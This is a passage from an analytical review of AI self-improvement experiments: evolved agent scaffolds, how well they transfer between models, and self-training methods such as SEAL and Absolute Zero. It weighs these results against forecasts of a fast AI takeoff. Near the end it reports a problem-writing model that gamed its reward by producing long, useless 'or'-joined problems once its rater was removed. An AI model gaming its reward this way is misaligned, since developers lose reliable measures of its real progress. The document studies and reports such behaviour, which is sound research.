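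The researchers took one hyperagent from each of the five runs on paper review and robotics, choosing those whose descendants had improved most, and gave them a new task, grading solutions to olympiad-level mathematics problems. The original meta agent had an imp@50 of 0.0 on this task, while the evolved hyperagents had 0.630. Transferring only the evolved meta agent gave 0.620, and transferring only the evolved task agent gave 0.100, so nearly all of the benefit came from the meta agent's procedure for making improvements. Meta agents from the adapted Darwin Gödel Machine, whose diagnosis step had remained fixed, had an imp@50 of 0.0.

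Some of the habits the evolved meta agents acquired are easy to understand. They wrote code that recorded scores across generations and showed whether they were rising or falling. They also kept notes. In one, the agent wrote that generation 55 was its most accurate paper reviewer but rejected too many papers, that generation 64 was better balanced, and that it should try to combine the two. Habits like these are useful in almost any search for improvements.

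This is better evidence of feedback than the Darwin Gödel Machine provided, but the size of the gain is hard to interpret. The mathematics graders also began at 0.0 because their answers were in the wrong format. Guessing among the four permitted grades would score about 0.25. The original meta agent did worse than that in all five runs, even after 50 attempts, which suggests that it usually failed to fix the format. The evolved meta agent fixed it and improved the graders further, but they still scored below ProofAutoGrader, a grader written by people, which scored 0.670 on the same test.

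A longer experiment tested whether improvements accumulate from one run to the next. Hyperagents from the earlier runs continued to modify themselves for 200 iterations on mathematics grading and reached 0.640. Hyperagents starting from scratch reached 0.610 in the same number of iterations, and the difference was not statistically significant. Earlier self-improvement gave the system a faster start, but there is little sign that it raised the level the system could eventually reach. In a separate run, starting from ProofAutoGrader, an evolved meta agent raised the grader's score from 0.670 to 0.700 on the test and from 0.561 to 0.601 on the full benchmark.

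Zhang and colleagues write that these results do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. The hyperagents could not alter their base models, the tasks, the scoring or, in the main experiments, the choice of parents. Acceleration would also require more than one improvement in the improver, and the team measured imp@50 only for the original meta agents and for evolved ones. Testing for acceleration would require a third measurement, on meta agents evolved for twice as long, to see whether the second gain was larger than the first.

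### Gains per round and what they cost

In experiments that report scores over many rounds, the gains mostly shrink. Hyperagents with a frozen, evolved meta agent reached 0.630 on mathematics grading in 50 iterations. When they could keep improving the meta agent, they reached 0.640 in 200 iterations.

Ren and colleagues' agent, which combines features from several variants of itself, shows the same pattern. It receives no benchmark scores while it evolves, so the researchers could score each generation afterwards. In one run with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the first accepted update raised its score from 60.0% to 81.7% on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder version of SWE-bench. The rest of the ten generations added 5 points, or three tasks. Two of the later updates made the agent worse, and half of the generations produced no acceptable update at all. Increasing the number of variants tried in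 each generation from three to seven raised the average score over three benchmarks from 70.5% to 76.1%, but with nine variants the average was 75.6%.

A poor starting scaffold leaves room for many easy improvements, which could explain a large first gain. Ren and colleagues therefore also started from mini-swe-agent, an established open-source agent, running on Claude Opus 5.5. Its score on the same 60 tasks rose from 71.7% to 73.3% after the first accepted change, 80.0% after the third and 83.3% after the sixth. This gain was smaller overall but was spread over several changes.

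These experiments have become much cheaper to run. Ren and colleagues reran the Darwin Gödel Machine with DeepSeek-V4-Flash for about $45 in 43 hours, compared with about $22,000 and two weeks for the 2025 run on SWE-bench. They ran the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor that chooses parents by how well their descendants perform, for about $30 in 16 hours. Their own method took about $8 and 5 hours because it doesn't test candidates. The reruns used fewer task attempts and a much cheaper model, so most of the saving on the Darwin Gödel Machine did not come from anything the agents discovered. Within a run, costs tend to rise. Zhang and colleagues found that their better agents cost more to run than the starting agent, because a scaffold that attempts each task several times uses more of the model's time.

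The reruns also cast doubt on how general the improvements are. The Darwin Gödel Machine rose from 60.0% to 86.7% on the SWE-bench Pro tasks it evolved on, but fell from 64.0% to 63.3% on SWE-bench Verified and from 64.0% to 62.7% on Polyglot. The Huxley version gained about a point on each of the latter two benchmarks. (With Qwen-3.7-Plus as the base model, both gained 6 points on SWE-bench Verified, and the Huxley version gained 8 on Polyglot.) If an agent improves on 60 tasks but hardly at all on other programming work, there is little reason to expect it to be better at rewriting its own code. The agent that evolved without benchmark scores did better on these two benchmarks, gaining 9.3 and 5.3 points with DeepSeek.

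Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) raised a more basic objection in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* ("harness" is another word for scaffold). A search that tests many scaffolds on the same tasks also makes many attempts at those tasks, so some of its success may be due to the extra attempts. They gave each method five rounds on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, and let all of them see the test results. Averaged over three models, evolving the scaffold solved 79.0% of the tasks at least once, compared with 82.0% for trying five times and 87.1% for keeping the scaffold and letting the agent revise its answer.

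In a separate test, the team evolved scaffolds on 45 tasks, used 10 more to select the best one, and tested it on 34 tasks not used in the search. The average score on those 34 tasks was 63.2% both before and after the search. This is strong evidence that a benchmark gain doesn't always mean a better agent. It is weaker evidence about self-improvement in general, because the search ran for only five rounds and used a different method from the Darwin Gödel Machine.

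Wang and colleagues got a different result with unfamiliar games. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of visual games whose rules the player has to discover. Its scores compare the number of actions a player takes with the number a human takes. With Claude Opus 4.8, agents that could revise their scaffold during a game scored 77.5, against 43.3 for agents that could only revise their play. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the scores were 38.2 and 21.1. On EdgeBench, a set of longer games, the gain averaged 11%. The researchers suggest that the games left more room for improvement, gave detailed feedback and depended more on having the right tools. The agents adapted each scaffold to a single game, so the experiment shows fast adaptation to a task more than a general gain in ability.

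### Why the gains might shrink

Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, offer a general reason to expect diminishing returns. Suppose an agent's work has a quality V that cannot exceed some ceiling B, and that round t of revision adds a gain ηₜ. The gains can never add up to more than the distance from the starting quality V₀ to the ceiling:

η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ B − V₀

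If there is a ceiling on how much an agent can improve, its gains must eventually shrink towards zero. Gains can stay steady or grow indefinitely only if the ceiling keeps rising, which requires the agent to keep adding to the set of changes it can reach.

The mathematics is elementary, as the paper notes. The interesting claim is that a scaffold can enlarge this set while the model stays the same. In the paper's example, an agent writes a script for running tests in isolation and keeps it for later rounds. The agent can then find repairs that were out of reach before because it had no way to check them. The paper also assumes that every frozen model has a limit on what it can do with any scaffold. If both are true, an agent that rewrites only its scaffold might speed up for a while but must eventually level off. Going further would require changing the weights. This agrees with Yudkowsky's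 view that improving everything except the part that does the thinking would not produce a foom.

One experiment tested part of the argument by letting agents revise their own solutions to 55 software problems over four rounds. On a scale where 1 means passing every test, the average gain per round fell from 0.097 to 0.036 and then 0.033 with Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 0.156 to 0.068 and then 0.029 with Claude Sonnet. The agents stopped working on a problem once they had solved it, so in later rounds the solved problems counted as zero gain and only the harder ones were left to improve. The scaffold stayed fixed throughout, so the experiment did not test what happens when it changes.

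The paper also examines 401 sessions in which programmers at a software company worked with AI. The amount of code changed usually fell from one commit (a saved set of changes) to the next, but it fell in much the same way in 9,395 sessions from before AI tools existed. People make large changes first and polish afterwards, so such a decline does not show a limit on what an AI can achieve.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose, but do not run, an experiment that could decide whether richer scaffolds let a model solve more tasks or only solve the same tasks sooner. It would hold the model fixed and compare four scaffolds: one without tools, one that can run tests, one that can also search code, and one that can write new tools and keep them. Every agent would work through every round, even after succeeding. The experimenters would record the gain per round and the share of tasks that an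 agent solves at least once in many attempts. If richer scaffolds only save time, this share will level off at the same value for all four. If they let the model solve more tasks, it will level off higher for the richer scaffolds, and only the agent that makes its own tools could raise that level during a run.

The game results from Wang and colleagues come fairly close to part of this test. With Claude Opus 4.8, agents that could revise only their memory scored 59.3 on ARC-AGI-3, and agents that could also write tools and skills scored 77.5. In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 1.5 with memory alone and 100 when it could also write tools. These differences suggest that a scaffold can improve what a fixed model achieves within a limited number of moves. They don't show whether the improvement continues from round to round, as sustained self-improvement would require.

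### What a benchmark run can show about takeoff

Benchmark scores cannot exceed 100%, so even a system that was getting better at improving itself would show shrinking gains as it ran out of tasks to solve. Ren and colleagues' agent had only 8 of its 60 tasks left when it reached 86.7%, so its flattening curve is weak evidence that self-improvement had stalled. A steep rise from a low score is equally weak evidence of an approaching takeoff, because fixing an output format can produce one.

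Comparisons within an experiment are more informative than the shape of a single curve. The fixed-editor version of the Darwin Gödel Machine and the frozen meta agents in *Hyperagents* both provide evidence that improvements can help produce further improvements. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey by Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), similarly concludes that some systems have improved how they produce later updates, in limited settings, but that reliable acceleration remains unproven. To detect acceleration, researchers would need to measure imp@k for several generations of an improver in a row, on new tasks with plenty of room for improvement and with the same budget each time. An imp@k that kept rising would count in favour of Yudkowsky's expectation. If it fell each time, that would count against a takeoff driven by scaffold edits alone, though not against one in which the system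 also improved its weights.

Even a run in which self-improvement accelerated would not settle the question of locality, which is whether one project could pull far ahead of the rest, because the run would contain only one system. Zhang and colleagues released the code of the Darwin Gödel Machine, so a rival could adopt its agents and develop them further, provided that the agents' edits to their scaffold also help the rival's base model.

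## Experiments that move an evolved scaffold to another model

Yudkowsky expected an AI's changes to its own code to be hard to pass on to a different AI. To test this for scaffolds, researchers evolve a scaffold with model A, freeze it so that nothing adapts it further, and run it with model B. They compare the result with B's score in the scaffold from which the search started. That second score is essential, because a strong model may do well in any scaffold. Dividing the gain on the new model by the gain on the original one gives a transfer ratio:

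r = (B in the evolved scaffold − B in the starting scaffold) / (A in the evolved scaffold − A in the starting scaffold)

If r is 1, the whole gain carries over. If r is 0, the evolved scaffold makes no difference to model B, and below 0 it lowers model B's score. The Darwin Gödel Machine's search on SWE-bench raised the score of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 20.0% to 50.0%. Zhang and colleagues then ran OpenAI's o3-mini in the same two scaffolds, and it scored 23.0% with the initial one and 33.0% with the evolved one. In this case r is 10.0 / 30.0, or 0.33.

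### The Darwin, Huxley and Mendel Gödel Machines

Two successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine have gone through similar tests. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that an agent's own benchmark score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. They therefore rate each agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor together with all its descendants:

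clade score = tasks the clade has passed / tasks the clade has attempted

Suppose an agent has passed 4 of 10 tasks and its two offspring have passed 15 of 20 between them. Its own score is 0.40, but its clade score, which pools the results of all three agents, is 19/30, or 0.63. The program picks an agent to modify at random, favoring those with high clade scores. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the clade score correlated at 0.78 with the best score later found among an agent's descendants, compared with 0.29 for the Darwin version's rating.

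*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) kept this way of choosing agents but changed the evidence an agent receives before it edits itself. The earlier systems showed the agent one failed attempt at a task, while this one usually shows it two attempts. Both may be the agent's own attempts at different tasks, which can reveal a habit that causes several failures. Alternatively, one may come from an agent on another branch of the family tree that tried the same task, perhaps successfully.

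The table shows the percentage scores from these experiments before and after the scaffold was changed. The Huxley results with Qwen and DeepSeek models come from Liu and colleagues, who ran that system for comparison.

| Search and test tasks | Source model | Source score | New model | New model's score | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin, SWE-bench (200 tasks for the new models) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0 → 50.0 | o3-mini | 23.0 → 33.0 | 0.33 |
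| | | | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 → 59.5 | 1.35 |
| Darwin, Polyglot (225 tasks) | o3-mini | 14.2 → 30.7 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0 → 33.3 | 0.08 |
| | | | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6 → 36.8 | 0.07 |
| Huxley, SWE-bench Lite (300 tasks) | GPT-5 mini | 44.0 → 49.0 | GPT-5 | unknown → 57.3 | unknown |
| Huxley, SWE-bench Lite (207 unseen tasks) | GPT-5 mini | 34.8 → 40.1 | GPT-5 | unknown → 48.8 | unknown |
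| Huxley, SWE-bench Verified (60 tasks) | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 68.3 → 73.3 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 50.0 → 60.0 | 2.0 |
| | | | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.0 → 70.0 | 5.0 |
| Mendel, SWE-bench Verified (60 tasks) | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 68.3 → 78.3 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 50.0 → 66.7 | 1.7 |
| | | | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.0 → 75.0 | 3.0 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 40.5 points from the Darwin scaffold, more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model on which the scaffold had evolved. Although Claude 3.7 Sonnet is newer, it scored a point lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the starting scaffold, apparently because that bare scaffold prevented it from using its abilities. Part of its gain therefore reflects its low starting score.

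The scaffold that evolved on Polyglot hardly transferred to other models. It had more than doubled o3-mini's score, but it helped each of the two Claude models solve only about three more of the 225 exercises. A ceiling cannot explain this, since both models still failed more than 60% of the exercises. One of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had written the edits in that run, yet they barely improved its own coding. These scores fit better with the view that the edits mostly repaired weaknesses particular to o3-mini than with Zhang and colleagues' interpretation of them as evidence that the improvements generalise across models.

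The Huxley agent of Wang, Piękos and colleagues scored 57.3% on SWE-bench Lite with GPT-5. The best officially checked agent on the leaderboard ran on Claude 4 Sonnet and scored 56.7%. They report no score for GPT-5 in the starting scaffold, so the experiment does not measure how much the evolved scaffold helped, and GPT-5 might have done nearly as well without it. The experiment does show that the scaffold still works when the model and tasks change at the same time, but not that the improvement carried over.

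The highest score in these papers has the same problem. Liu and colleagues took a scaffold evolved on Polyglot with Qwen3.6 and ran it with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which solved 96.9% of the full benchmark. Qwen3.6 had already reached 93.3% in that scaffold, so a better model could add at most 6.7 points. Without DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score in the starting scaffold, the 96.9% is little evidence about whether the scaffold's gains transfer.

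### How much the ratios can bear

Transfer ratios as high as 5 are imprecise because they are based on small numbers of tasks. In a set of 60 tasks, each one is worth 1.7 points. The Huxley scaffold gained three tasks with Qwen3.6 and fifteen with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a ratio of 5. If it had solved one task fewer with Qwen3.6, the ratio would have been 7.5, and with one more it would have been 3.75.

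A rough standard error for a score p on n tasks is √(p(1 − p)/n). Near 50%, this comes to about 6.5 points for 60 tasks and 3.5 points for 200. The difference between two such scores is noisier still, although running both scaffolds on the same tasks removes some of the noise. The Mendel scaffold's gain of 30 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro is too large to put down to chance. Its gain of 10 points with the source model is less secure. (One passage in the paper's appendix even gives the source model's final score as 61.7%, which would be a loss, but three of its tables give 78.3%.)

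Another difference is that Qwen3.6 could reason at length before acting, while Liu and colleagues ran the DeepSeek models with that mode switched off. This may be why DeepSeek-V4-Pro started so low, below the smaller DeepSeek model. A scaffold that makes an agent read the tests and check its work may replace some of the missing reasoning. If so, the gain might shrink with reasoning switched on.

Selecting the winning scaffold biases the ratio in the other direction. A search tries many scaffolds with the source model and keeps one that scored well, partly through luck. That luck doesn't carry over to the new model, so even a scaffold that helped both models equally would tend to show a smaller gain on the new one.

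### Transfer between rival companies' models

Larger and more recent experiments often find gains across company lines. In *StarHarness* (2026), a scaffold evolved with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 improved every other model tested on three benchmarks of business and IT tasks, including Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.4 (source) | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen, 27 billion weights | GPT-5.5 |
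|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITBench | 40.0 → 75.0 | 33.1 → 79.4 | 25.6 → 70.0 | 50.8 → 78.7 |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym | 23.3 → 43.7 | 13.6 → 31.1 | 18.2 → 38.8 | 37.8 → 48.5 |
| AutomationBench | 57.1 → 83.2 | 29.6 → 70.0 | 48.2 → 75.5 | 59.6 → 84.9 |

GPT-5.5, the strongest of these models, gained less than GPT-5.4 on all three benchmarks. Its gains were 0.80, 0.52 and 0.97 times as large. Most of this apparent loss of transfer was a ceiling effect, because GPT-5.5 had fewer failures left to fix. The scaffold removed 57% of GPT-5.5's failures and 58% of GPT-5.4's on ITBench, and 63% and 61% on AutomationBench. GPT-5.5 clearly benefited less only on EnterpriseOps-Gym, where the figures were 17% and 27%, and it ran at a higher reasoning setting there.

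Room for improvement also matters when each model gets its own scaffold. In *HarnessX* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 evolved scaffolds for three models on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. Opus's close relative Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 11.2 points, GPT-5.4 gained 20.9 and the small model Qwen3.5-9B gained 44.0. The paper attributes the differences to how well each model did at the start. Likewise, a transfer ratio above 1 can mean only that the new model had more failures that were easy to fix.

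Other transfers between companies brought smaller gains. In *HarnessCompass* (2026), a scaffold evolved with GPT-5.4 raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 70.0% to 73.8%. On tasks the search had not used, the score rose from 70.2% to 73.6%, so familiarity with the tasks cannot explain all of the gain. *SelfSearch* (2026) reports transfer in both directions between OpenAI and DeepSeek models. Two scaffolds found with GPT-5.6 Sol raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's score on SWE-bench Verified from 81.7% to 83.3% and 85.0%, and two found with DeepSeek V4 Pro raised GPT-5.6 Luna's from 75.0% to 79.2% and 76.7%. In *Multi-Agent Harness Optimization Across Node, Edge, and Graph* (2026), a scaffold from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite added 4.0 points to GPT-4o mini's score on financial tasks and 5.4 to Claude Haiku 4.5's. Each gain is small, but so many in the same direction would be hard to explain if scaffolds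 worked only with the model that produced them.

Evolved scaffolds don't reliably transfer better to related models, either. *HarnessNet* (2026) tested an ALFWorld scaffold evolved with Qwen3.5-9B on two other small models, both of which had failed most of the tasks without it. With the scaffold, Ornith1.5-9B, a further-trained version of Qwen3.5-9B, completed 49.5% of the tasks, while Google's unrelated Gemma 4 model completed 68.8%. If an evolved scaffold contained something like Yudkowsky's private language, Ornith should have had the advantage.

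### Scaffolds that stop helping or do harm

Some scaffolds clearly fail to transfer. *SEAGym* (2026) swapped evolved scaffolds among DeepSeek-V4-Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.1 from the Chinese company Z.AI, and tested them on 55 command-line tasks and expert-level questions in mathematics and physics. Each model gained from its own scaffold, but the swaps had mixed results. DeepSeek's scaffold raised DeepSeek's score by 9.1 points and GLM's by 7.3, but lowered GPT-5.4's by 3.6. GPT-5.4's scaffold raised GPT-5.4's score by 5.5 points and lowered GLM's by 7.3, a ratio of −1.3.

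The paper attributes the difference to the failures each search tried to fix. DeepSeek's failures led to edits that checked answers, recovered from tool errors and cleaned up leftover files. GPT-5.4's led to stricter rules about output files and how much checking was enough. An edit helps another model that makes the same mistakes, but can get in the way otherwise. This explanation is plausible, but the harm is uncertain, since 7.3 points on 55 tasks is four tasks and 3.6 points is two.

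Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) report a larger set of failures in *VERSE*. They used several search methods to evolve ten scaffolds with a small model, then moved them to two much larger models, Qwen3-Coder-480B and DeepSeek V3.2. They tested each scaffold three times on 108 recent software repairs. The average gain across the ten scaffolds was close to zero. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 28.1% with the starting scaffold and scored lower, between 24.4% and 27.2%, with eight of the ten evolved ones.

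All ten comparisons for DeepSeek use the same starting score, which has a standard error of 2.2 points. If that score was slightly too high by chance, several of the losses may not be real. But an error of that size could not have hidden a large general gain, so the experiment is good evidence that many evolved scaffolds stop helping when the model changes.

One scaffold, found by a search that combined VERSE with the HarnessX method, was an exception and raised Qwen3-Coder-480B from 13.9% to 21.0%. The team compared the logs and found that, with the starting scaffold, Qwen made every file change through a shell command, which failed in eight tasks because of how it handled quotation marks. The evolved scaffold included an editing tool that avoided the shell. Qwen used it on all 108 tasks, and the edits in those eight tasks succeeded. There was no comparable jump on another benchmark, where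 agents did not pass their edits through the shell in this way.

Wang, Ge and colleagues conclude that repairs to problems many models share will transfer, but adjustments to one model's behavior will not. This would also explain the split in the Darwin results, since the SWE-bench scaffold gained a better file editor, which almost any model can use. The distinction resembles Hanson's between modular features, which move easily between systems, and features that depend on the rest of a design. A scaffold can contain both kinds, and the search that produces it does not have to separate them.

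Further evolution with the new model can repair some failed transfers. A scaffold from the HarnessX method scored 24.7% when the team first moved it to DeepSeek V3.2, below the starting scaffold. After one more round of evolution with DeepSeek, it scored 33.3%, well above the starting scaffold. For both large models, the best result after two rounds came from adapting an inherited scaffold rather than starting over. But one of the other scaffolds got worse with adaptation, falling from 26.9% to 22.8%. The gains on financial tasks from *Multi-Agent Harness Optimization* also grew after further search with the new models. A rival that copies a scaffold may therefore get a useful starting point even when the copy does not help at first.

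Transfer may become harder if developers shape the model and the scaffold together. *CoTrace* (2026) describes an experiment in which training changed a model's weights while its scaffold also evolved. It reports that a substantial part of the resulting gain depended on keeping the two together. In the ordinary scaffold, the original model solved an average of 18.7 of 89 command-line tasks, a version trained on examples solved 18.3, and a version trained further by trial and error solved about one more than the original. A company that trains its models inside its own scaffold could therefore end up with improvements less useful to others, even if it publishes the scaffold.

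### The scaffold a rival already has

Nearly all these experiments measure the gain over a simple starting scaffold. That comparison is right for testing whether an edit works on another model, but a competing company already has a scaffold that its engineers have worked on for months or years. The company would gain nothing from copying an edit that adds a tool it already has, such as a file editor.

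*TransHarness* (2026) cites an experiment in which an evolved version of a simple scaffold still scored lower than OpenCode, a mature coding agent built by people, on the same tasks with the same model. A rival using OpenCode would have had no reason to switch to the evolved scaffold, although it might have borrowed individual ideas. A real competitor would therefore probably benefit less than the transfer ratio suggests. For the same reason, the owner's lead is smaller than its gain over a bare scaffold suggests.

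Even a gain on several models can come from fitting the scaffold to the test. If the search and the transfer test use the same tasks, the scaffold may carry advice about those tasks from one model to the next. Wang, Zhu and colleagues found that their evolved scaffolds brought no average gain on unseen command-line tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 did not change, and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4, so there was no general improvement to transfer. A convincing test has to change the model and the tasks together, and also report the new model's score with the starting scaffold. *HarnessCompass* comes close to this by testing on tasks that the search had not used, and it reports a gain of 3.4 points.

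### From portable improvements to a distributed takeoff

Evolved scaffolds partly fit a distributed takeoff. They are readable code, and some have improved models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek without anyone translating them. This is evidence against Yudkowsky's expectation that changes to source code would be hard to pass on, at least for fixes to common problems. It doesn't affect his argument about the apple, which concerned learned content.

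A defender of Yudkowsky could reply that the models are too alike for a fair test. Most current language models have related architectures and learned from overlapping text. They all accept written instructions and can call tools in similar ways. Yudkowsky had expected AIs with much more varied designs, and a scaffold of English prompts and Python code might be useless to an AI that worked on some other principle. This objection limits what the experiments show about minds in general, but it is a weaker defense of his forecast, because Hanson had predicted that commercial developers would converge on common standards.

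Secrecy is a more serious reason to doubt that improvements spread in practice, even if they can, because the researchers in all these experiments already had the files. When Zhang and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine, the best agents on SWE-bench were closed systems that, they say, often relied on techniques teams of experts had developed by hand. Other developers might well have benefited from those techniques but could not copy them from a public repository.

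Researchers have also reused parts of the Gödel machines themselves. Wang, Piękos and colleagues built their system on the Darwin system's published code, and Liu and colleagues adopted the Huxley system's way of choosing agents. In both cases, though, people shared methods that people had invented, in a field where researchers expect to publish.

A published improvement can spread further than a more portable one that its owner keeps secret. Competitors can get 40% of the gain from a published improvement with a transfer ratio of 0.4 as soon as they install it, whereas they get nothing from a secret one with a ratio of 0.8 until they rediscover it.

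Portability can also help a single project pull ahead. Companies replace their base models often, and if a scaffold worked only with the model that produced it, its owner would have to start the search again after each replacement. If the scaffold carries over, the owner can add its earlier improvements to the new model. Gains survived a change of model within one company's range in the Darwin experiment (Claude 3.5 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and in *StarHarness* (GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5). Yudkowsky's leading project would need this portability to accumulate its advances.

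A positive transfer result is thus compatible with both kinds of takeoff. To tell them apart, an experimenter could take a scaffold that improves on the best one its owner already uses, then try it on the owner's next model and on the current models of several rivals. The experimenter should compare each result with how that model performs using the best scaffold its developer already has. If the owner's next model repeatedly gained much more than the rivals' models, improvements would mainly benefit the project that made them, as Yudkowsky supposed, even when everyone had the files.

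Existing results on this point conflict. The Darwin scaffold removed half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures on SWE-bench but only 13% of o3-mini's. On ITBench, the *StarHarness* scaffold removed similar shares of failures for the owner's next model, GPT-5.5 (57%), and the rival's model, Qwen (60%). On the other two benchmarks, GPT-5.5 did worse than Qwen on one and better on the other. Both experiments used simple starting scaffolds, so they do not show how much a well-equipped competitor would gain.

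If the owner and its rivals did gain about equally from an improvement, the deciding observation would be how soon the rivals obtained it. If they copied it or found it themselves before the owner had used it to produce the next one, the lead would stay small, as Hanson expected. If the owner regularly completed several further rounds first, it could pull ahead even though the improvements would have worked for everyone.

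## Experiments on models that train themselves

Self-training comes closer than scaffold rewriting to the self-modification Yudkowsky described in 2008. But it produces small adjustments to billions of weights, which nobody can read as instructions the way they can read the scaffolds in those transfer experiments. Researchers have studied how far such changes can improve a model and whether a different model can acquire what the first one learned.

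### How SEAL writes its own training data

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, built SEAL, a method that teaches a language model to write material for its own further training. They call a piece of this material a self-edit. Their main experiment used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, which has about 7 billion weights. The model had to learn the facts in a short passage well enough to answer questions with the passage out of sight. One round of SEAL has four steps:

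1. The model reads a passage and writes a list of things that follow from it. This list is the self-edit. The model writes five for each of 50 passages.
2. For each self-edit, a standard training procedure updates a temporary copy of the model on the passage and the list.
3. The updated copy answers questions about the passage from memory. Its accuracy is the reward.
4. The program keeps the best self-edit for each passage and trains the original model to write more like it.

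In symbols, with θₜ for the model's weights in round t:

θ′ = train(θₜ, self-edit)

θₜ₊₁ = train(θₜ, the self-edits whose θ′ scored best)

The first line teaches a copy of the model about one passage. The second makes the model better at writing self-edits, so SEAL, like the evolved meta agents in *Hyperagents*, improves a procedure for making improvements.

The table shows the percentage of questions the model answered correctly after two rounds, both when it studied one passage at a time and when it studied 200 together.

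| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and Qwen's own list, before SEAL | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and a list by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and Qwen's own list, after SEAL | 47.0 | 43.8 |

With one passage, Qwen's lists raised its score 6.2 points above what it got from the passage alone before SEAL, and 13.5 points above it afterwards, so the model had become about twice as good at teaching itself. Further rounds brought diminishing returns. Zweiger and colleagues suspect that the model had quickly settled on one useful style, breaking a passage into simple facts. With 200 passages, SEAL improved the score from Qwen's lists by only 2.8 points.

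In another experiment, the self-edit also specified the settings for the update. Meta's small Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct model worked on ARC puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of grids and applies it to a new grid. With ready-made tools, the model could rotate or flip the examples to get more of them, and it could set the size of each weight adjustment and the number of passes through the data. After SEAL, 72.5% of its self-edits led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before. A configuration designed by people reached 100%. The test had only eight puzzles, and the team had picked puzzles that the model could solve with good settings. The result shows that a model can learn to choose settings, but it is only weak evidence about harder puzzles.

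SEAL depends on people for its reward, because each passage came with a set of questions and answers. The model also cannot change how training turns a self-edit into new weights. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up study, points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the system, whereas SEAL's self-edits only supply data and settings to a fixed update procedure.

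The experiments also showed that a model that stores every lesson in the same weights can lose old lessons as it learns new ones. When Zweiger and colleagues updated the model on one passage after another, its accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined, although it did not collapse and the team had included nothing to prevent forgetting. This matters because a takeoff requires improvements to accumulate. Scaffold rewriting largely avoids the problem, since adding a file editor to an agent's scaffold does not remove its search tool.

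### Models that invent their own problems

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models without human-written exercises. Their main runs started from two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, one specialised in programming. The model proposes problems and solves them, and software that runs Python programs checks the results. Each problem involves a program, an input and an output, and the solver has to supply whichever is missing. For example, the model might propose a program that adds up the digits of a number, with 482 as the input. Python runs the program and gets 14, and the solver must then reach the same answer by reasoning through the code.

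The model also earns a reward for proposing a problem, which depends on s, the share of its own attempts that succeed:

reward = 1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1

The model earns a reward of 0.75 for proposing a problem that it solves in one attempt out of four. It earns nothing for a problem that it always or never solves, because it could learn nothing from such a problem. As the model improves, it has to propose harder problems to earn the same reward.

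The programming version's average score on coding and mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 problems that people had collected, scored 48.6. Most of the gain was in mathematics, where the score rose from 23.9 to 39.1 although the model had trained only on code.

Larger models gained more, with the 3-billion-weight version improving by 5.7 points and the 14-billion version by 13.2. On problems like those they practised, the smallest model levelled off, while the 7-billion and 14-billion models were still improving after 200 training steps. This is what one would expect if more capable systems are better at improving themselves, as Yudkowsky believed. But this compares models that Alibaba had built at different sizes, and does not show a single model improving faster as it learned.

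Zhao and colleagues also trained a version that was rewarded only for solving problems, not for proposing good ones. Starting from the general Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 39.8, this version reached 45.4 and the full system reached 46.8. Learning to set better problems therefore accounted for 1.4 of the 7 points gained, while practice at solving them accounted for the other 5.6.

### A longer run and its ceiling

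*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines why systems of this kind tend to stall, and tests a successor for much longer than earlier studies did. The system starts from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, which DeepSeek had already trained heavily to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. One copy of the model, the solver, tries to prove 3,323 theorems. For each theorem still unproved, a second copy writes an easier, related problem for practice. The Lean compiler checks the solver's proofs, and a third copy, the Guide, rates the practice problems.

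The second copy, which writes the problems, earns a reward equal to a difficulty score multiplied by the Guide's rating. When the team removed the Guide, the problem writer began earning rewards for problems that weren't useful. Eventually, more than 80% of its problems ended in several alternatives joined by "or", and their conclusions grew to almost ten times the usual length. The solver could prove many of them, but they did not help it with the target theorems. When the team instead stopped training the problem writer, the solver soon mastered all the problems it could write.

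With the Guide, the system kept proving new theorems over 200 rounds. To estimate where it would end up, Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of theorems proved so far:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

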